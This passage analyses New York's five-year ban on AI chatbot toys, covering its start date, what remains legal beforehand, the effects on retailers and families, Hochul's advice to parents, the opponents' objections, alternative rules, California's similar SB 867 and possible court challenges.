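The ban would have started after Christmas even if legislators had not lengthened the wait from sixty days to ninety. Under the original wait, it would have started on January 23.

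| If Hochul had signed on | Start after 60 days | Start after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2026 | October 28 | November 27 (Black Friday) |
| September 28 | November 27 (Black Friday) | December 27 |
| October 28 | December 27 | January 26, 2027 |
| November 24 (actual date) | January 23, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |

For the ban to apply by Black Friday, Hochul had to sign it by August 29. The extra thirty days would have pushed the ban past Black Friday only if she had signed between August 30 and September 28. The table includes October 28 because she signed the law on chatbots and minors that day (Holt, 2026, *New York Governor Signs AI Chatbot Child Safety Law*). Even if she had signed both bills then, the toy ban would have come too late for Black Friday.

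The Assembly had voted by June 4, which left at least 86 days for an August signing. It isn't known whether Hochul or the sponsors tried to get the bill signed that early.

Legislators could have limited the effect of Hochul's timing by making the ban start as soon as she signed it, three days before Black Friday. But shops would already have been holding stock for the busiest weekend of the year, and having a chatbot toy for sale is itself a violation. Some waiting period was fair to them, and once the signing slipped to late November, any period longer than a month would have ended after Christmas.

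The legislature also had reason to expect a late signature. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reported on December 22, 2025, that Hochul had just signed a batch of the session's last technology bills, and the New York Law Journal mentions other AI bills she signed on December 1. A ninety-day wait from either date would have ended in March, so anyone who wanted the toys gone by Christmas 2026 couldn't safely rely on a ninety-day clause.

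In the reports by Hughes, Giella and Fingerlakes1.com, neither Hochul nor the sponsors gave a reason for the ninety-day gap before the ban starts. The gap gives shops time to clear their stock and the state time to write any rules it needs, which the law allows it to do in advance. But that doesn't explain why Hochul signed the bill in November rather than August.

Hochul warned holiday shoppers about the 90-day delay, McKay (2026) reports in *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*.

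### What stays legal until February 22?

Until the ban starts, companies may still make, distribute and sell chatbot toys in New York, in shops and online. *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda* (Clark, 2026) tells readers they still have time to buy a "creepy toy".

The Fingerlakes1.com staff report *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026) points out that the ban may still cover a toy that is available in December. Nobody has approved the toys still on the shelves, though some shoppers may assume otherwise because the governor has already signed the ban.

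Large retailers voluntarily pulled some of the toys. But the day after the signing, Giella found a wide range of AI toys in shops and online. None of the reports on the signing mentions Hochul asking retailers to stop selling them before the ban took effect, although only a voluntary halt could have kept the toys out of New York shops that December.

The October law will also apply before the toy ban does. If it covers toys, as its wording suggests, companies must remove certain features for minors from January 1. A bear that asks a child unprompted emotional questions on Christmas morning might have to stop a week later, while shops could keep selling the bear for another 52 days. The company could make the change through a software update, perhaps without the family knowing why.

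The law is less clear about online orders placed just before the deadline. If a parent in Rochester pays for a talking robot on Friday, February 19, and it arrives the following Wednesday, the sale arguably took place in time. But the law also forbids companies to "distribute" the toys, and delivering one probably counts. It makes no exception for orders already paid for. A cautious company would stop taking New York orders early enough to deliver them all by February 21.

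Returns could also be a problem, because "exchange" is one of the forbidden acts. The word may mean only barter, but it could also cover a shop replacing a broken toy with a new one. Even if it doesn't, supplying the replacement could count as distribution. The shop can still refund the money, but a family that buys a chatbot toy for Christmas may not be able to get a replacement if it breaks after the ban starts.

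### What happens to unsold stock?

Shops have only the ninety days before the ban to sell their remaining stock. From February 22, a business that "holds for sale" any chatbot toy in New York breaks the law, no matter when it bought the toy.

A shop can avoid this by returning leftover toys to the supplier or moving them to another state, but it should do so before the deadline, because shipping them in March could count as distribution. It is also unclear whether a warehouse in Buffalo could keep chatbot toys for customers in Ohio. The law forbids holding a toy for sale "in this state," which could mean that the toy is in New York or that the sale will take place there. The first reading seems more natural, and it would require the warehouse to move its stock.

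FoloToy puts its AI in a removable box, so a shop could take out the box and sell the bear as an ordinary stuffed animal. This would be hard to do with a Miko robot. Storing the toys until the ban expires in 2032 is also unattractive, because that might still count as holding them for sale, and few people will want a chatbot that is five years old.

Shops that still have chatbot toys in January and February will want to sell them quickly, most simply by cutting the price. Unfortunately, parents who thought the toys too expensive in December may then buy one at half price just before the ban begins. The large retailers' removals should make this less common by reducing the stock left to sell.

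The legal threat to a small shop may be weaker than it looks, because the attorney general can probably enforce the toy law only against operators. But a shop that kept the toys on display would risk bad publicity, and its suppliers might refuse to send more.

Families can keep the toys they already own and any they buy before the ban takes effect. The law doesn't require recalls or refunds, and companies don't have to tell owners about faults that testers have found. A toy bought in December could therefore keep talking to a child for most of the five-year sales ban.

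Whether a toy keeps talking depends on the company that makes it. The toy could stop if the company went out of business or left the American market, and losing sales in New York could make some companies less willing to keep paying for the servers.

### What did Hochul tell parents to do?

Hochul's spoken warning at Grandma's Place was general. She said there were harmful toys on the market, and in the remarks that Hughes and Giella quote, she didn't name any of them. Her more practical advice was a set of questions for parents to ask before buying a toy. Giella reports that the governor encouraged them to look beyond the packaging and find out:

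- how the toy uses AI;
- what information the AI collects; and
- whether it can have open-ended conversations with a child.

*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* gives a narrower version of the first question, whether the toy has a built-in AI companion. BKReader's *New York Introduces Five-Year Ban on AI Chatbot Toys* adds a fourth question, whether the toy has parental controls, but doesn't make clear that it came from Hochul.

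According to TechRadar's headline, Hochul also told parents "to play with children in a way that 'stretches their imagination'." As worded there, the advice asks parents to join in the play as well as choose the toy. She gave it at a Harlem store full of books and ordinary toys. The advice also fits the worry in Gounardes's June release that chatbot toys would crowd out other kinds of play.

The word "imagination" is too vague to help shoppers much, though, because companies also use it to sell chatbot toys. Giella quotes marketing for the Miko 3 robot that calls it an experience "designed to inspire curiosity, imagination and growth." A grandparent who remembered only "imagination" from Hochul's advice could buy the robot and believe they had followed it.

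### Can a shopper answer the questions?

The question about open-ended conversation is the most useful of the three and the easiest to answer. Toy makers advertise this feature as a selling point, so a shopper who sees "endless" or "unscripted" conversations on a product page has the answer without having to understand the technology. The question also matters because open-ended conversation makes the toys so hard to check before sale.

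But the answer doesn't distinguish a bad chatbot toy from a better one. Kumma and Alilo's bunny can both hold an open-ended conversation, but the bunny did much worse in PIRG's 2026 tests. The question works well for parents who want to avoid chatbot toys altogether. Those who still want one have to find out how well its guardrails work, and that information is unlikely to be on the box.

It is harder to tell how a toy uses AI. Some companies state a toy's purpose openly. Miko calls its robot a "companion," and Giella describes the ebloma yeti as an AI companion for children who like calm interactions. Those descriptions are a good reason to look more closely, but "AI companion" has a narrower meaning in New York law, so the ban might not cover a toy with those words on its box and might cover one without them. Shoppers also can't always find out whose model a toy runs on, as with FoloToy's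 bear. PIRG wants toy companies to say more about their safety measures.

A shopper has to read the privacy policy, usually online, to find out what data a toy collects. *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* recommends checking both the policy and the product description for recording, parental controls and open-ended conversation. A shopper can rule out a toy if its policy is alarming or missing. A reassuring policy is less useful because the toy may not behave as the company promises, as PIRG found with Ropet's camera setting. Parental controls have the same problem, since a parent can't check in the shop whether an advertised screen-time limit works.

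A parent could learn more by talking to the toy before wrapping it. The conversation would have to be long, perhaps half an hour, because some toys' guardrails weakened only after 20 minutes or more. Even then, the toy might answer differently the next day.

This advice is in some tension with the case for the ban. If parents could easily find out what a toy collects and how it will behave, they could protect their children themselves, and the state would have less reason to ban it. Hochul could respond that the advice was a stopgap because, for ninety days, the state could only warn people. That is reasonable, but families still had to rely on their own checks during the weeks when they were most likely to buy a toy.

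The advice also had little time to spread. Hochul gave it on a Tuesday, three days before Black Friday, and BKReader published its version on Saturday, November 28, after many people had done their shopping. It may have reached relatives and friends later than parents, since they follow news about children's toys less closely. They are also less likely to know what a child's parents would allow. Fingerlakes1.com suggests that they ask the child's parent or caregiver about a toy's connected features before buying it.

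## What did opponents object to, and what other policies were available?

The best-known opponent of New York's ban is the Toy Association, the trade group for American toy companies. It opposes moratoriums and supports "a study approach" to children's safety, according to *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), a page on The Dispute Index, which tracks public disputes. Individual toy makers have said less. Hughes quotes none of them in his report on the signing, and in December Miko defended its robot's test results.

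### Are the existing rules enough?

The Toy Association argues that toys are already heavily regulated. In a statement it reaffirmed in October 2025, the group said that every toy sold in the United States must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests, that toy companies follow the federal children's privacy law, and that ASTM, which writes technical standards, has published guidance for connected products.

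But by the association's description, the 100 standards protect children's "physical safety." They cover hazards such as a bear's eye coming off in a toddler's mouth, but not what the bear says. The privacy law deals with data, and in 2025 PIRG could start talking to one bear without being asked for a parent's permission. So the existing rules leave out most of what worried Hochul, and companies don't always follow the rules that do apply.

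To fill the gap, The Toy Association was working with member companies and outside lawyers in March 2026 on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines," according to its *AI in Toys* (2026). The Dispute Index reports that the association was still developing guidelines when Hochul signed the ban eight months later. Good guidelines could be useful, since toy companies know their products better than legislators do. But voluntary guidelines bind only the companies that adopt them, and careless companies have the least reason to adopt them.

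The association's preference for study is harder to dismiss. If the toys had stayed on sale while officials studied them, researchers could have observed New York families using them, and legislators would have had evidence before banning them. Legislators instead cut the study from the bill and kept the ban, which the association opposed.

Joe Frost of Alliance4Children, a British nonprofit, gave Giella the obvious reply that children "must never be the testing ground" for technology that could harm their emotional development. That is a good reason not to leave the toys on sale for years while waiting for results. But the same objection will apply when the ban ends if the toys return in 2032 and nobody has studied them by then.

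### Should a privacy law have come first?

Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, wanted New York to pass a data privacy law first. Its executive director, Julie Samuels, told Route Fifty in March that the state lacks "a consistent foundation of rules" for how companies use personal data. She argued that narrower proposals on games and toys could build on that law later.

A general law makes sense for the privacy complaints because it would also cover devices that a toy ban leaves out. A company that misuses recordings from a toy rabbit could do the same with recordings from a tablet or a doorbell.

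But a privacy law wouldn't stop a toy from explaining how to light a match or from begging a child to stay. New York also didn't have to choose between a ban and a privacy law, since the legislature could pass a toy ban in 2026 and a privacy law afterward. Samuels's argument would be stronger if the ban made a privacy law harder to pass, but she didn't say that it would.

### Do faults in some toys justify banning all of them?

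The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to California's similar bill in comments it sent to legislators in March. The comments, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), called the bill "overly broad" because it would ban the toys regardless of what safety measures their makers took. New York's ban also applies even if a company shows that its toy is harmless.

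PIRG's 2026 tests partly support the objection. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations and Curio's Grok had strong guardrails, but the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny did badly. A law that removes all four toys from the market also punishes the companies that tried to make theirs safe.

The best reply to opponents is that the state had no reliable way to separate safe chatbot toys from unsafe ones. No agency has an approved test for whether a toy's conversation is safe, a toy may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and its maker can change the model overnight.

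That explains why New York couldn't publish a list of safe toys in 2026, but not why the law has no exception for a company that finds a way to prove in 2028 that its toy is safe.

California's legislature passed a conditional rule of this kind in 2025. The bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of specified harmful conduct. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13 because he thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots.

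Newsom's worry shows how close a strict safety condition can be to a ban. Nobody can currently guarantee that a chatbot will never say something harmful, so companies might have found the condition impossible to meet. But as the technology improved, a conditional rule would let a company start selling a toy once it could show the toy was safe, whereas New York's law makes every company wait until February 2032.

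### Who should have to prove what?

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Opponents want the state to show that a toy is harmful before banning it, while supporters think companies should show that a toy is safe before selling it.

American law already requires proof before sale for some products and not for others. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but a company can publish a new board game without showing that it is good for children. A chatbot toy falls somewhere between the two. It is a toy, but companies design it to form a relationship with a child who may be three years old.

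Supporters of the California bill argued that the usual advice to buyers is inadequate. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored it, said young children often believe conversational AI has human-like knowledge and authority, and may follow its recommendations even when they are wrong. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), the legislature's official analysis of the bill, reproduces the argument and the research behind it. Those studies, from 2017 and 2019, concern voice assistants and predate these toys, but they are still relevant because a toy with a face and a friendly voice seems at least as likely to win a child's trust as a smart speaker.

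The American Academy of Pediatrics in California also supported the bill. Much of its evidence was about teenagers and has little bearing on preschoolers, including a survey in which 33% of young people had used AI companions for social interaction. More usefully, the Academy noted that the bill did not restrict ordinary interactive toys or educational technology, so children would lose only toys built to simulate companionship.

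If children lose only five years of access to talking toys, putting the burden on the companies seems reasonable, because children can play with silent toys in the meantime. A child who benefits unusually from a talking toy would lose more, perhaps one who finds it easier to practice speaking with a robot than with an adult. New York's law makes no exception for therapy or supervised research. Adding one would have reduced that loss without returning the toys to ordinary shops.

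### Does a ban discourage safer toys?

The Reason Foundation also argued that California's bill would discourage "innovation, investment, and industry collaboration" on safety. A company that can't sell a toy has less money and less reason to improve it.

Kumma is the best example for this argument, because FoloToy repaired the bear when it could still hope to sell it. Under a ban, the company might have dropped the bear instead. But Alilo tried to repair its bunny and failed, which suggests that market pressure isn't dependable.

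The incentive also remains under New York's law. About one American in six lives in New York or California, so toy makers can still sell to most of the country. Amazon's December removals matter more to them than either state's law. The companies that supply the models also have reasons to make them safer for children who use them on phones and computers.

A temporary ban can even encourage companies to improve their toys if they know what they must do before it ends. Legislators could have said they would let the toys return if independent tests showed, for instance, that a toy kept to its limits for an hour of conversation and didn't pressure children to stay. The final text (New York State Senate) sets no such standard. A company that wants to prepare for 2032 has to guess what would satisfy the legislature, or hope that legislators let the ban expire.

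### What does a pause achieve if nobody has to study the toys?

The ban will reduce the number of small children in New York who get a chatbot toy, even if no one does any research. If the toys are harmful, that is a benefit regardless of what happens in 2032.

The expiry date's benefit for policy is less certain. Supporters say the ban is modest because it ends unless legislators renew it. This does limit the damage if supporters were wrong, since the law can lapse without a majority voting to repeal it. But although legislators will have to decide in 2031 whether to renew the ban, no report is due before then. They may know little more than they did in 2026, and will probably rely on whichever side is more persuasive at the time.

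The ban could also make the evidence harder to collect, because researchers will find fewer children in New York who own the toys.

Legislators could fix this without changing the ban. They could order and fund a study due a year before the ban expires, and let researchers use the toys with consenting families. They could also require companies that want to sell the toys again to hand over test results and, with parents' permission, samples of real conversations. This would give the Toy Association much of the study it asked for while keeping the toys out of shops.

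### How does California's moratorium compare?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar ban, SB 867, on September 10, 2026, 75 days before Hochul signed New York's. New York's legislature had passed its bill first, in early June. SB 867 reached Newsom on September 9, and he approved it the next day, according to the bill history in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

| | New York | California |
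|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children 12 and under | For children under 16 |
| What the AI must do | Simulate a relationship using all three features in the state's definition | Be able to meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship |
| Start | February 22, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| End | February 22, 2032 | January 1, 2031 |
| Required study | None | None |
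| Who can sue | The attorney general | A person whom a violation has injured |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's SB 867, gave much the same reason for a pause as Gounardes. He said in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that parents rely on consumer safety laws and that the state needed time to apply "those same standards" to the technology in toys. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records an Assembly vote of 74 to 1.

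A December 31 draft of California's bill (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025) covered toys for children 12 and under, as New York's law does. By May legislators had raised the limit to under 18, and the final law covers toys for children under 16. A talking robot designed for 14-year-olds is therefore illegal to sell in California if it contains a companion chatbot, but probably legal in New York.

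California's definition of the AI is also harder to avoid because it doesn't require unprompted questions about feelings. A bear that never asks them might fall outside New York's ban, but if it acts like a friend and remembers the child from one day to the next, it is probably still illegal under California's law. A toy without that kind of memory might fall outside both laws.

New York's enforcement looks stronger, at least against toy companies. Its attorney general can act before a toy has hurt anyone and can seek large daily penalties. In California, someone has to suffer an injury before suing under this law. A parent might argue that paying for an illegal toy is an injury, but few would go to court over a $100 bear. (California prosecutors may also be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices.)

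The California Retailers Association wanted the law to punish only shops that "knowingly" sold a forbidden toy, because a shop may not know what a toy's software does. Neither California's final text nor New York's includes that word. A small shop could make an honest mistake, especially in New York, where legality may depend on whether a robot asks one kind of question. A knowledge requirement would protect that shop, but it would also reward shops that avoid finding out what they sell. Legislators could instead have required a warning before any penalty.

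The Civil Justice Association of California opposed the bill outright, arguing that its definition of a toy was too vague and could invite lawsuits. The association was responding to a version that covered toys for under-18s. The final law narrowed the definition somewhat by lowering the age and specifying a "physical product." The objection is weaker against New York's law, which uses a detailed federal definition of a children's toy and gives private citizens no right to sue.

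In June, the official analysis listed only these two groups as opponents of the bill. The Toy Association was already tracking the bill but isn't on the list. It may have lobbied privately or objected later, but SB 867 doesn't seem to have faced the kind of public campaign that larger technology bills often do.

California's law expires almost fourteen months before New York's. If chatbot toys return to California in 2031, New York's legislators can see how the toys behave before deciding whether to extend their own ban. They can also see what California requires of the toys, if anything.

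### Could New York have regulated the toys instead?

Other states have mostly regulated what chatbots do. Between January 1 and June 1, 2026, at least ten passed laws on AI companions or similar technology, according to the Toy Association. The laws in Oregon and Washington, which the association summarized in March, are good examples of how a state might regulate a chatbot toy.

Both prohibit sexually explicit content, require companies to detect signs that a user may be suicidal, and restrict chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Oregon's law also bans rewards designed to keep people engaged, so Miko might have to drop the gems it gave children for playing each day. These rules directly address several of PIRG's findings and let companies keep selling toys that comply.

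Some of the rules suit toys badly, though. Washington requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI. These may help a teenager, but Gounardes argued that children under five can't tell an AI from a human, and a toy bear's reminder may mean nothing to them. A standard for toys would need different requirements, such as long test conversations before sale, new tests whenever the company changes the model, and a microphone that works only while the child presses a button.

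PIRG's recommendations could supply some alternatives to the ban. Giella reports that the group wants companies to stop designing toys as children's friends, provide better parental controls and disclose more about safety. Requiring the first by law would remove the feature that the ban targets while still allowing a toy that answers questions about dinosaurs.

California also considered stricter regulation alongside its ban. SB 1119, another Padilla bill, would cover children's use of companion chatbots in any product and require annual independent audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*. Public prosecutors and children harmed by violations could sue. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Assembly on August 31 and returned to the Senate.

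The audits would address the main weakness of voluntary guidelines, which is that companies vouch for themselves. They would also produce regular evidence about the products. But the Civil Justice Association opposed SB 1119 as well as the toy ban, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and a technology trade group. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which supported the toy moratorium, also opposed SB 1119, so regulation was not an easy compromise between the two sides.

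The Business Council of New York State also objected to regulation. It said in May that the separate bill on chatbots and minors had an overly broad definition and would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools, Bloomberg Government reported. Hochul signed that bill anyway, so New York will have both a regulatory law and a ban. If the rules work well for chatbots on phones, it will be harder to argue that toys need a ban.

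New York could also have banned the toys only for children under five or six, whom Gounardes considered most at risk, and set safety rules for toys aimed at older children. This would have given older children's families more choice, but the age limit would have been easy to get around because siblings share toys and companies could have relabeled theirs for ages six and up.

Maryland's bill to regulate AI toys died. Pluribus News mentions the federal bill but doesn't give its terms. A national rule would suit toys sold online across the country, but its effect on New York would depend on whether Congress let states keep stricter laws.

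### Could a court or the federal government block the ban?

Apparently nobody had sued to stop New York's ban by early December 2026. On November 26, The Dispute Index listed a challenge from a toy company or industry group as "not yet known." A company that wanted to keep selling the toys would have reason to sue before February 22, when the penalties start.

Its best argument would probably be free speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had relied on studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court found that they didn't prove the games caused it. The evidence that chatbot toys harm children's development is even weaker. Gounardes's argument that nobody yet knows the effects is a sensible reason for legislators to be cautious, but it could weaken the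 state's case in court.

New York would reply that it is regulating a product, as it might regulate a dangerous crib. The law applies to toys that simulate a relationship, regardless of what they discuss, and a court might not treat a chatbot's replies the way it treats a game designer's work. Hochul's defense of the law could weaken the state's argument, because she talked mostly about what the toys say.

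The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to create a group to handle litigation over them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the order as "aiming to override state AI laws." The order came almost a year before the toy ban. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

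The toy ban seems an unlikely first target for a federal lawsuit. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules, but the Toy Association's summary says it also called for stronger protection of minors and for preserving states' ability to deal with local concerns. A lawsuit to overturn the ban would be hard to reconcile with those goals, and California's nearly unanimous votes suggest it would be unpopular with both parties.
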